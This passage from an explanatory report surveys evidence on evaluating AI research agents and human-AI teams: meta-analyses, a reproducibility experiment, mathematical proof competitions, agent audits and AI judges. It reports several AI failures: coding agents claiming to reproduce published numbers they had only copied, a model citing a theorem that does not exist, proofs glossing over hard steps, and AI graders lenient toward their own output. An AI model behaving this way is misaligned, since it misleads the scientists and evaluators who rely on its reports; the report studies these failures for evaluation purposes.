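| Augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The analyses share hardly any studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 isn't evidence that synergy has become harder to achieve, because the intervals overlap widely.

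The 171 synergy effects come from only 54 experiments, while the augmentation effects come from 451. About seven of every eight experiments, then, did not test whether the AI would have done better alone. The 2024 analysis included only experiments with all three conditions, so its two averages describe the same experiments. In the 2026 analysis, most of the experiments in the augmentation average are not in the synergy average, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments with an AI-alone condition may differ from the rest in other ways.

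Defining synergy as doing better than the better partner also biases the test slightly against the combination. Suppose the person, the AI and the combination would all score 75 in the long run, but chance shifts each measured average by about 2 points. The higher of the first two averages will typically be about 76, so the combination will seem to be about a point worse. The effect is largest when the two partners are about equally good and the experiment is small. It probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, but it is a reason not to read much into a slightly negative result from a single small study.

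### Variation between experiments

The averages are a poor guide to any particular laboratory because some combinations worked very well and others did harm. In the 2026 analysis, an estimated 92.9% of the variation in results for augmentation, and 93.8% for synergy, reflects real differences between studies rather than chance (a statistic called I²).

In the 2024 analysis, the strongest predictor of synergy was which partner was better alone. When the human was better, the combination outperformed both partners (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) but much better than the human alone (g = 0.74). The 2026 analysis again found more augmentation when the AI was stronger. If this pattern holds for research, augmentation will become easier to show and synergy harder as agents improve.

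The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 results, synergy was −0.27 when people chose among fixed options (decision tasks) and 0.19 when they created content such as text or images (creation tasks). The positive result for creation could be due to chance, but the difference between the two was statistically significant. Accepting or rejecting an agent's claims is a decision task, and drafting a literature summary is a creation task. The better result for creation needs some caution in science, because if readers score a summary by its overall quality, a fluent error may not lower the team's score.

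In the 2026 findings, augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Augmentation was also higher when the AI explained its answers, whereas explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 findings. One possible reason is that explanations can make people follow the AI more often, as they did in some of the reliance experiments. Following the AI more often raises people's scores when the AI is more accurate than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as exploratory. They tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. For example, experiments that divide the work may also use easier tasks.

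How well an agent signals doubt can matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose one agent is right on 80 of 100 claims and equally confident about all of them. A scientist who is right 70% of the time on her own can do little better than follow it every time and get 80 right. Another agent is right on only 75 claims but marks 30 as uncertain, including 20 of its 25 errors. She gets 65 right by following it on the other 70 claims, and about 21 more by using her own judgement on the 30 uncertain ones. Her total of about 86 is higher than she or either agent could reach alone.

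*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) derives this kind of reversal mathematically, assuming a person who knows how accurate she is and always follows the better source. Li and Steyvers also tested the idea on 110 people who judged which colour was most common among moving dots. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. An agent that writes every claim in the same assured tone, including its errors, gives no such signal, which makes synergy harder to reach.

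### Checking an automated meta-analysis

The 2026 meta-analysis is largely an AI-generated result, so its readers face the same question as the scientist with the 100 claims. To check it, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers themselves at each stage (screening, full-text review and extraction). They also had a model from a different company recheck a random sample of 30 at each stage.

| Stage | Result of the AI audit |
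|---|---|
| Screening abstracts | Agreed on 90% of decisions; the rest were borderline |
| Reviewing full texts | Agreed on 83%; the auditor could not open the other papers |
| Extracting numbers | Found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers |

This is reassuring about gross errors in the extracted numbers. But even a perfect auditor could find no errors in a sample of 30 papers if almost 10% of all the papers contained one. The auditor was also an AI, and models from different companies can misread a paper in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own review a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits.

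Other tests look for problems in the literature rather than in the data extraction. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 outlying experiments, the synergy estimate shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but stayed clearly negative. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method for filling in missing studies added none, though they say this doesn't settle whether any are missing. The augmentation estimate of 0.53 may therefore be somewhat too high.

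### An experiment with researchers

Few of the experiments in these averages resemble checking a scientific paper. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) reports a large randomised experiment that comes much closer.

The organisers held seven one-day events between February and November 2024. They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams of about three. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours for three tasks:

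1. Reproduce selected results, by running the original code on the original data and getting the published numbers.
2. Find errors in the code or data. The organisers had chosen papers with errors that they knew about but that were not yet public.
3. Propose and run two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding survives reasonable changes in method.

The 33 human-only teams could not use AI, while the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT without reading the paper, data or code themselves, although nobody enforced this. The AI-led teams only approximate an AI working alone, because people still wrote the prompts and ran code on their own computers when ChatGPT couldn't run it.

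The models used in the working paper *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) are now old. Teams had GPT-4 at the February and May events and could also use GPT-4o from June. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini were available at the last three events, in October and November, but could not open files.

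The table gives the final results. Its last column converts the difference between AI-assisted and human-only teams to Hedges' g, and negative values mean the AI-assisted teams did worse. Brodeur and colleagues label the spreads behind these figures as standard errors, but their p-values are consistent only with standard deviations.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
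| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% | −0.09 |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 | −0.17 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% | −0.06 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 | +0.19 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 | −0.48 |

Only the difference in major errors is statistically significant (p = 0.049, or 0.006 after adjusting for team size, event and skill). A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly coded outcome. The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI.

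The result doesn't fit the pattern from the 2024 meta-analysis, in which human-AI combinations did best when people were better than the AI. Here people were far better than the AI, but teams that used it were no better at reproducing results and found fewer major errors. Reproduction had little room to improve, since 94% of teams succeeded without AI, but error detection had much more, since the three groups together missed about 85% of the known errors on average.

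### Completion and error detection

A research institute that looked only at the reproduction rate would conclude that ChatGPT was harmless. If it looked only at major errors, using data from the same teams on the same day, it would probably stop people from using ChatGPT to check papers.

The two outcomes can differ so much because a wrong analysis is often reproducible. In the protein example, where the instrument recorded failed readings as zeros, anyone who reruns the agent's code will again get 8 units instead of the true average of 10. A completion measure counts this as a success.

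The errors in the experiment were often of this kind. A paper on deterring terrorism recorded zero attacks for some European countries in years its data didn't cover. In other papers, the code duplicated rows when it merged two datasets. The programs ran without error messages, so a reader has to know what the numbers are supposed to mean to notice the fault.

It is less clear why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. In the working paper, Brodeur and colleagues suggested that teams relied too heavily on ChatGPT, following its suggestions and looking no further. But in their final analysis, teams that used ChatGPT more found more errors. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and heavy users may have differed in other ways, but it doesn't support the over-reliance explanation. People without AI may also have tried harder because they felt responsible for the outcome,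 or because they wanted to show what human experts could do. Participants received co-authorship regardless of how well they performed.

The evidence of harm also has weak points. The human-only advantage was concentrated among teams using the statistics program Stata. For known errors, the share that AI-assisted teams missed was only about 4 percentage points higher than for human-only teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Part of the human-only advantage may therefore come from errors that the organisers hadn't listed in advance.

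Error counts also take more judgement than completion rates. In the working paper, human-only teams found more minor errors than AI-assisted teams (1.42 against 0.94). In the final version, that order is reversed, but the reproduction rates are unchanged.

Error detection is a better main outcome than completion for evaluating scientists' trust because, unlike completion, it gets worse when people accept a plausible result without understanding it. Completion is also worth reporting, but it can't by itself support a claim that scientists work safely with an agent.

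### Newer systems

The 37% reproduction rate of the AI-led teams does not show how well current agents perform. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The corresponding figures for Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1% and 35.8%.

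These rates aren't directly comparable with the 37%. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out identical all three times people ran the code, except for ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. They didn't test human or AI-assisted teams, so their study measures only AI working alone and can't show augmentation or synergy.

The ten impossible tasks are the most relevant to fluent errors. Both agents correctly reported every time that they could not reproduce the result when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. They tended to report the paper's number as if they had reproduced it. Having the paper slightly improved both agents' scores on the full set of tasks, so the overall completion rate rose even though this more serious failure appeared.

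Other recent work also focuses on reproduction. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tests whether AI can repair broken analysis code and restore the original results. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and Piao, 2026) uses agents to rate how reproducible a paper is, and reports a 21.9% relative improvement over the best earlier system. Restoring the original result is useful if that result was right, but the repaired code will also reproduce a wrong one.

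### Speed and self-reported gains

Users notice time savings more easily than other gains, but they don't always judge them well. In focus groups after the reproduction experiment, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the measured times show no clear gain.

The best-known evidence on this gap comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. A random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results correspond to these times:

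| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

Although the developers were experts on their own code and had just done the work, they believed that AI had saved them 20 minutes when it had slowed them down by 19.

The slowdown may not apply to newer tools. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no change. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Trials of research agents could have the same problem if scientists come to depend on the agents.

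Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but by the median estimates their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can increase more than value because, for example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week but not need the dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between people's estimates and measured results, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

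A measure of the hours a research agent saves should subtract the time spent checking its output and correcting mistakes found later. The quick reader saved 25 more hours than the careful scientist but left 14 more wrong claims in her paper. If finding and correcting each of these claims takes more than about two hours, she saves less time overall than the careful scientist.

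## Establishing which AI results are correct

The four counts, RAIR and RSR, and synergy all require evaluators to know which results are right. In most of the reliance experiments they did know, because the researchers had picked birds, hotel reviews or skin lesions with known answers. In new research, the answers are rarely known in advance. For example, the scientist would have had little reason to ask the agent for a proof if somebody already knew whether the agent's bound held with a single constant for every n.

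A faulty answer key can also favour the less accurate reader. Suppose the experts who check the agent's 100 claims mark 5 of the 20 errors as correct. The quick reader accepted all 5 and the careful scientist rejected all 5. Scored against this key, the quick reader's correct decisions rise from 82 to 87 and the careful scientist's fall from 94 to 89. The gap shrinks from 12 decisions to 2 because the same fluent prose misled both the experts and the quick reader.

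Evaluators have four main ways to establish ground truth.

| Method | Cost and speed | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine checking of a proof | Often seconds or minutes to run, but someone has to write the formal proof and confirm its statement | A valid proof of the wrong statement passes |
| Expert refereeing | Days of specialist time for a short proof, and months at a journal | Referees miss a subtle gap |
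| Reproduction or experiment | Minutes to rerun code, months or years for some experiments | A rerun repeats any fault in the data |
| Expert ratings of plausibility | Minutes per claim | Raters favour what they already believe |

No single method would catch all four sample errors in the agent's report. A proof checker can't detect that a cited experiment was done in mice, and rerunning the code reproduces the wrong protein average. An expert who only rated the four claims for plausibility would probably accept most of them.

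### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. A small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If the check succeeds, the theorem, exactly as written in Lean, follows from the axioms. Any surrounding prose has no effect on the check, so a fluent but invalid argument fails.

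Checking a proof by computer is often quick. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran a small Lean proof about odd integers in about 50 seconds. Long proofs take longer, but a computer can repeat the check as often as needed.

A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The agent's proof shows how easily this can go wrong. Let f(n) be the quantity the theorem bounds. The two statements below use nearly the same words.

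- **Intended:** there is a constant C such that, for every n, f(n) ≤ C.
- **Mistranslated:** for every n, there is a constant C such that f(n) ≤ C.

The mistranslated version is true of every function, even an unbounded one like f(n) = n, because one can choose C = f(n) separately for each n. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, and the problem would no longer include the difficulty that the agent skipped.

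Jiang and colleagues list other things to look for in a translation: a changed domain, an added assumption, a missing case or a weakened conclusion. A reader should also check that the file contains no placeholders for missing steps and no unexpected axioms. These checks require mathematical knowledge but take far less time than following a long proof line by line.

The best-known example from 2026 concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up". In September, OpenAI announced a proof by one of its models. The proof ran to 166 pages, according to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), and came with a Lean version.

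Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't overturn the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, but a different one from the written proof. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

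A mathematician who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean version once she has confirmed that its statement matches the one in the paper. But if she wants to use an estimate from the middle of the paper, she has to check that estimate herself, without relying on the Lean version.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating ordinary mathematical language into a formal one is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a question that no program can answer in every case. This rules out an automatic translator that is always right, but it doesn't prevent a mathematician from confirming that a particular translation is faithful.

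Machine checking also covers only part of what AI systems produce. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports that 719 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were still published late that month, and that fewer than half had their main result checked in Lean. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (Roberts) mentions later corrections and withdrawals. Outside mathematics, Lean can check a derivation but not whether a drug slows memory loss in patients.

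### First Proof and the cost of refereeing

When no formal proof exists, someone has to check the argument by reading it. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has tried to do this for AI-written proofs three times in 2026, with stricter rules each time.

In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research as the first batch of *First Proof*. They had solved all ten but had never made the answers public, so an AI system could not look them up. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later. Grading still requires an expert to read each new proof, because a question can have several valid ones.

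Nobody formally graded the AI solutions to First Proof's first batch of math problems. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, language models collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and couldn't always tell how much people had helped. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI acknowledges that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement.

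The organisers ran the second batch themselves. As Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe, they gave four AI systems ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human help. A technical failure cost one system one problem, which left 39 solutions. In June, about 30 expert referees met at Harvard for two days to grade them. The organisers had replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and assigned two or three referees to each solution. The referees chose among four grades:

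- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing a flaw would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. Referees who were unsure about a gap counted it as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair it without anyone reviewing the repair. Evaluators could use the same test for other kinds of research.

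| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system both used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as their main model and called it many times. Princeton's result may understate what Momus can do because technical faults corrupted part of its run.

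The referees reported the same fault found in the agent's proof in the running example. AI solutions tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". One solution to a problem about matroids (abstract models of dependence) was generally clear and readable, but at the crucial step it gave only a vague paragraph and cited several important works that were irrelevant to the claim.

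Other solutions relied on results that the cited papers did not contain. For a geometry problem contributed by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer in a few easy steps. That paper contains no such theorem. On a problem about random processes, the same system cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that exceptions are possible on a set of measure zero. The entire difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

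Jiang and colleagues tabulate the referees' individual recommendations, which were split between passing and failing on only one of the 39 solutions. That is good agreement, but it can't reveal mistakes that all the referees of a solution made. If three referees each had an independent 20% chance of missing a gap, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). A gap that most specialists find hard to see would get past all three much more often.

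Thirty people working for two days is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half for each solution of at most 12 pages. The referees were paid. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI-generated solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task" (*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). According to the same article, peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more.

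### Charging for wrong answers

Experts probably spent more than half of that time on solutions that failed. In June, there was no penalty for submitting a bad proof, although the referees spent a day or more reading each one.

The organisers changed the scoring for the third batch, in October 2026. Referees scored each solution's correctness from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. A problem with no submitted solution scored 0. First Proof (2026) explains that negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one.

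Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A system that has a probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

points if it submits. This is positive only when p is above 50%, so a system that expects to fail does better to leave the problem blank. If a wrong answer costs c points, submitting pays only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). A laboratory that considers a wrong proof three times as costly as a right one is valuable would set c to 3, and a system should then submit only if it is more than 75% sure.

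The next table shows the results. Its last column is a simplified score, with 1 point for each correct solution a system submitted and −1 for every other solution it submitted. The real scores had finer gradations.

| System | Correct | Submitted but not correct | Not submitted | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | +8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 | 3 | 0 | +4 |
| MerLean (academic team) | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
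| Siege (Anthropic, using Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 | 2 | 5 | +1 |
| Humanize (open-weight model Kimi K3) | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

MerLean solved four problems and Siege three, so MerLean ranks higher if only correct solutions count. But MerLean's referees also had to read six failed proofs, compared with two for Siege. The simplified score reverses this ranking. A scientist who has to check every proof herself might well prefer Siege, at least if she has other ways to approach the five problems it left blank.

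Abstaining on some problems was only partly successful for Siege. Three of the five solutions it submitted were correct (60%). GPT-6 Astra answered every problem and got a higher share right (70%). Abstaining makes the submitted answers more reliable only if a system can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

The price of producing proofs has fallen much faster than the time needed to read them. First Proof reports that GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36 in total and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. The grading again took 30 experts two days. Poor writing is part of the difficulty, since even ProofCouncil received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its solutions.

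### Redoing the analysis: the Kosmos audits

Claims about data and literature can't be formally proved, but evaluators can often redo the work behind them. Kosmos, an AI research agent from Edison Scientific, is much like the one in the running example. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) had independent scientists check 102 statements from its reports, and the scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate.

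Accuracy depended heavily on the type of statement. In a report on the protein experiment, "the treatment lowers the protein by 20%" would be a data analysis statement, and "earlier trials found the same" would be a literature statement. "The treatment therefore works by blocking the protein's production" would be a synthesis statement, which interprets several findings together. The intervals below are calculated from the counts.

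| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The overall figure is high partly because more than half of the statements were about data analysis. Scientists are likely to care most about the synthesis statements, where a new idea would appear, and the agent was right on little more than half of those. There were only 19 of them, too few to estimate the rate precisely. Still, a reader who expects 80% of the agent's conclusions to hold up because 80% of its statements do is probably too trusting. Some of the 47 accurate data statements could also rest on faulty data, which repeating an analysis doesn't reveal.

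Experts can't always reach a verdict, so an audit needs a rule for answers of "unsure". Suppose experts check 100 claims from an AI agent and mark 70 as right, 12 as wrong and 18 as unsure. The agent's accuracy is 85% if the evaluators drop the unsure claims (70 of 82), 70% if they count them as wrong, and 88% if they count them as right. Dropping them usually overstates the agent's accuracy, because the claims that experts can't settle are likely to be the harder ones. Evaluators should choose the rule before they see any answers, and publish the number of unsure claims so that readers can apply a different rule.

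A separate study, *When AI Does Science* (2025), went further than checking statements by testing three of Kosmos's radiation biology hypotheses on existing gene data. In such data, a gene can appear to predict an outcome merely because many genes do, so the study compared each proposed gene or group of genes with others picked at random.

- **Not supported.** Kosmos proposed that cells with a greater capacity to repair DNA damage respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps control damaged cells. The correlation was weakly negative (−0.40) and no different from that of random genes.
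- **Partly supported.** Kosmos proposed that the activity of two genes predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One of them, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70, which fewer than 1 in 200 random genes could match. The other, OGT, showed only a weak association.
- **Uncertain.** A set of 12 genes predicted the return of prostate cancer somewhat better than guessing (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the size of the effect was not unique to those genes.

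The study counts these as one false hypothesis, one well-supported discovery and one plausible but uncertain result. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an accuracy rate, but they show why the choice of comparison matters. An evaluator who asked only whether the 12 genes did better than chance would have called that hypothesis confirmed. The false hypothesis sounds reasonable, since p53 is a well-known part of the response to DNA damage.

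### Asking experts what seems plausible

Experiments are slow, and evaluators often want to judge hypotheses that nobody has tested. The easiest substitute is to ask experts how likely each hypothesis is to be true.

In an unusually large study, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that AI had generated from the scientists' own papers, so every rater knew the subject. But the scientists rated ideas as more likely to be true when the ideas resembled their own.

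This may be because ideas close to a scientist's published work are more likely to hold up, since they build on findings that have already survived some scrutiny, or because scientists favour their own way of thinking. Only experimental outcomes could distinguish between these explanations. As with the answer key described at the start, the danger for evaluators is that an AI system that learned to echo each reader's own papers would look more accurate without being so.

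*SciPredict AI Research Scientist* also provides direct evidence that experts find it hard to predict results. Specialists correctly predicted the outcomes of experiments only about 20% of the time, and leading AI models between 14% and 26%. Predicting an outcome is harder than judging whether a hypothesis is reasonable, so experts may be better at rating plausibility than these results suggest. Even so, it would be unwise to mark a scientist's decision as wrong because a panel found the claim implausible.

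Plausibility ratings are useful for deciding which hypotheses to test first, as long as evaluators report them as opinions and don't use them to mark hypotheses as right or wrong.

### AI judges as graders

Many evaluators now use an AI model to grade results. It costs little, takes seconds and isn't affected by fatigue. Whether it can replace an expert depends on how closely its verdicts match those of experts and whether it makes the same mistakes as the system being tested.

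AI judges and scientists agree only weakly on hypotheses. In the study by Bao and colleagues, their ratings correlated at no more than 0.35. A correlation of 0.35 means that one set of ratings accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other (0.35² ≈ 0.12). Evaluators therefore can't substitute AI ratings for the scientists' own, though the low correlation doesn't show which set is closer to the truth.

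*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI judges with a panel of human reviewers on 70 one-page research proposals, which student teams had written with or without AI. GPT-4.1 came closest to the panel's scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, its scores differed from the panel's average by 0.48 points, while a typical individual reviewer's differed by 0.57. But GPT-4.1 was worse than individual reviewers at picking the best proposal for each research question. It agreed with the panel on 55% of the questions, compared with 70% for individual reviewers.

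These two results are compatible because most proposals scored between 3 and 4. A judge who gave every proposal a 3.6 would rarely be far from the panel's average but wouldn't help anyone choose between proposals. Evaluators who report only how close a judge's scores are to the panel's could easily approve a judge like this.

GPT-4.1 also seemed to favour proposals written with AI. It rated them 0.13 points higher on average than the others, while the human panel gave both groups an average of 3.605. GPT-4.1 gave an overall score of 4 or more to 94% of the AI-assisted proposals and 76% of the rest. The human panel gave such scores to 28% and 21%, respectively.

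The evidence for this bias is suggestive but not strong. When Chen and colleagues tested whether the gap between GPT-4.1 and the panel was larger for AI-assisted proposals, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may have scored proposals on some topics higher. The 70 proposals were two drafts from each of 35 teams, so the effective sample size is smaller than 70. But even a modest bias would matter in a comparison of scientists with and without AI, because it would look like a benefit of the AI.

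In mathematics, where experts can usually agree on the right answer, AI judges have missed serious errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A panel of AI verifiers approved its proofs for all six problems. Official graders gave four of the proofs full marks and the other two 1 point out of 7 each. A separate jury of AI models, used as an independent check, also credited the two flawed proofs.

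AI systems are especially lenient when they grade their own work. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues had AI agents review the intermediate results they had written themselves, and the agents rejected only 3 of 831. A new AI verifier then re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, or about 10%. Those 206 were not chosen at random, so the 10% is not an estimate of the overall error rate, and the new verifier could also be wrong. Still, using a separate reviewer made the review stricter.

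The quality of the prose may sway an AI judge that reads only the finished text, as it may sway a hurried human reader. An AI judge that can also open the cited papers, data and code has more evidence to check the result against. Before relying on either kind of judge, evaluators should have experts grade a sample of the same results, and look in particular at how many wrong results the AI judge marks as correct.

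### Grading a sample

When it is impractical for experts to check every claim, evaluators can have them check some. Most claims in the agent's report are easier to verify than a research proof, but even at two hours each, experts would need 200 hours to check 100 claims.

Having experts check only the claims a scientist disputed may save time, but it misses any wrong claims the scientist accepted. The quick reader rejected 6 claims, of which 4 were wrong and 2 were right. An expert who checked only those 6 would find that the reader was right about two-thirds of them, but would learn nothing about the 16 wrong claims the reader accepted.

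An expert can estimate how many wrong claims the quick reader accepted by checking a random sample of them. If the expert checks 30 of the 94 accepted claims, about 5 will turn out to be wrong, or 17%, which suggests about 16 wrong claims among the 94. The estimate is rough, since 5 in 30 is compatible with anything from about 7 to 32 wrong claims. But checking the sample and the 6 rejected claims takes 72 hours, instead of 200 for all 100 claims, and it shows that the quick reader accepts wrong claims. Evaluators can also reduce the work by planting errors, because they already know that those claims are wrong.

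### Correct, new and properly credited

A correct result can still repeat earlier work, in whole or in part, without crediting it. A scientist who accepts such a result has made the right decision by every reliance measure, but she could still be accused of plagiarism when she publishes it.

Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a problem to First Proof's second batch that was related to his earlier theorem on Möbius bands, the loops made by joining the ends of a strip of paper after a half-twist. Three AI systems solved it by adapting the argument of his published paper, but none credited him for it. ProofCouncil followed parts of the paper line by line, including the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA system cited two much older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited him, but only as background to a different part of the proof.

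All three solutions passed with minor revisions. The organisers had told referees not to lower the grade of a comprehensible and correct proof because of its citations, however bad. This rule is sensible for measuring correctness, but it made a pass weak evidence of good scholarship. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 11 of the 17 solutions that passed.

Poor citations also make it harder to judge what an AI system has contributed. In the first batch, AI solutions to the tenth problem used a published technique without citing it, and the contributor's own solution had not used that technique. The contributor explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that two AI solutions were suspiciously alike, which prompted a search for the original source. If there had been only one solution, the technique might have been mistaken for a new idea. AI systems do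 sometimes produce new arguments. In the second batch, ProofCouncil solved the problem on random processes differently from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) scores each solution separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. Of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions, 7 were correct, but only 4 had citations that referees considered adequate. ProofCouncil had 9 correct solutions and 7 with adequate citations. Evaluators in other fields could also record separately whether each claim is right, whether it is new, and whether it credits the work it depends on.

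Unpublished sources are harder to find than published ones. In October 2026, CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had called a CRISPR-like enzyme system found by Anthropic's Claude agents "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic says that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts. Laboratory tests of the enzymes could not settle whether the agents' finding drew on the team's work, because answering that requires records of who knew what, and when.

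## Building a test set that contains convincing errors

Once evaluators can tell right results from wrong ones, they need enough wrong ones for scientists to judge, but a reasonably good AI agent produces few.

Suppose evaluators want to estimate how often scientists accept a wrong result, to within 10 percentage points either way. The number of wrong results that scientists have to judge is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.10²,

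where p is the true acceptance rate and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. The evaluators don't know p in advance, so they assume 50%, the value that requires the most judgements: 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96. How many results they have to collect to find 96 wrong ones depends on how often the agent errs. The last column uses the two hours per claim assumed earlier for an expert check.

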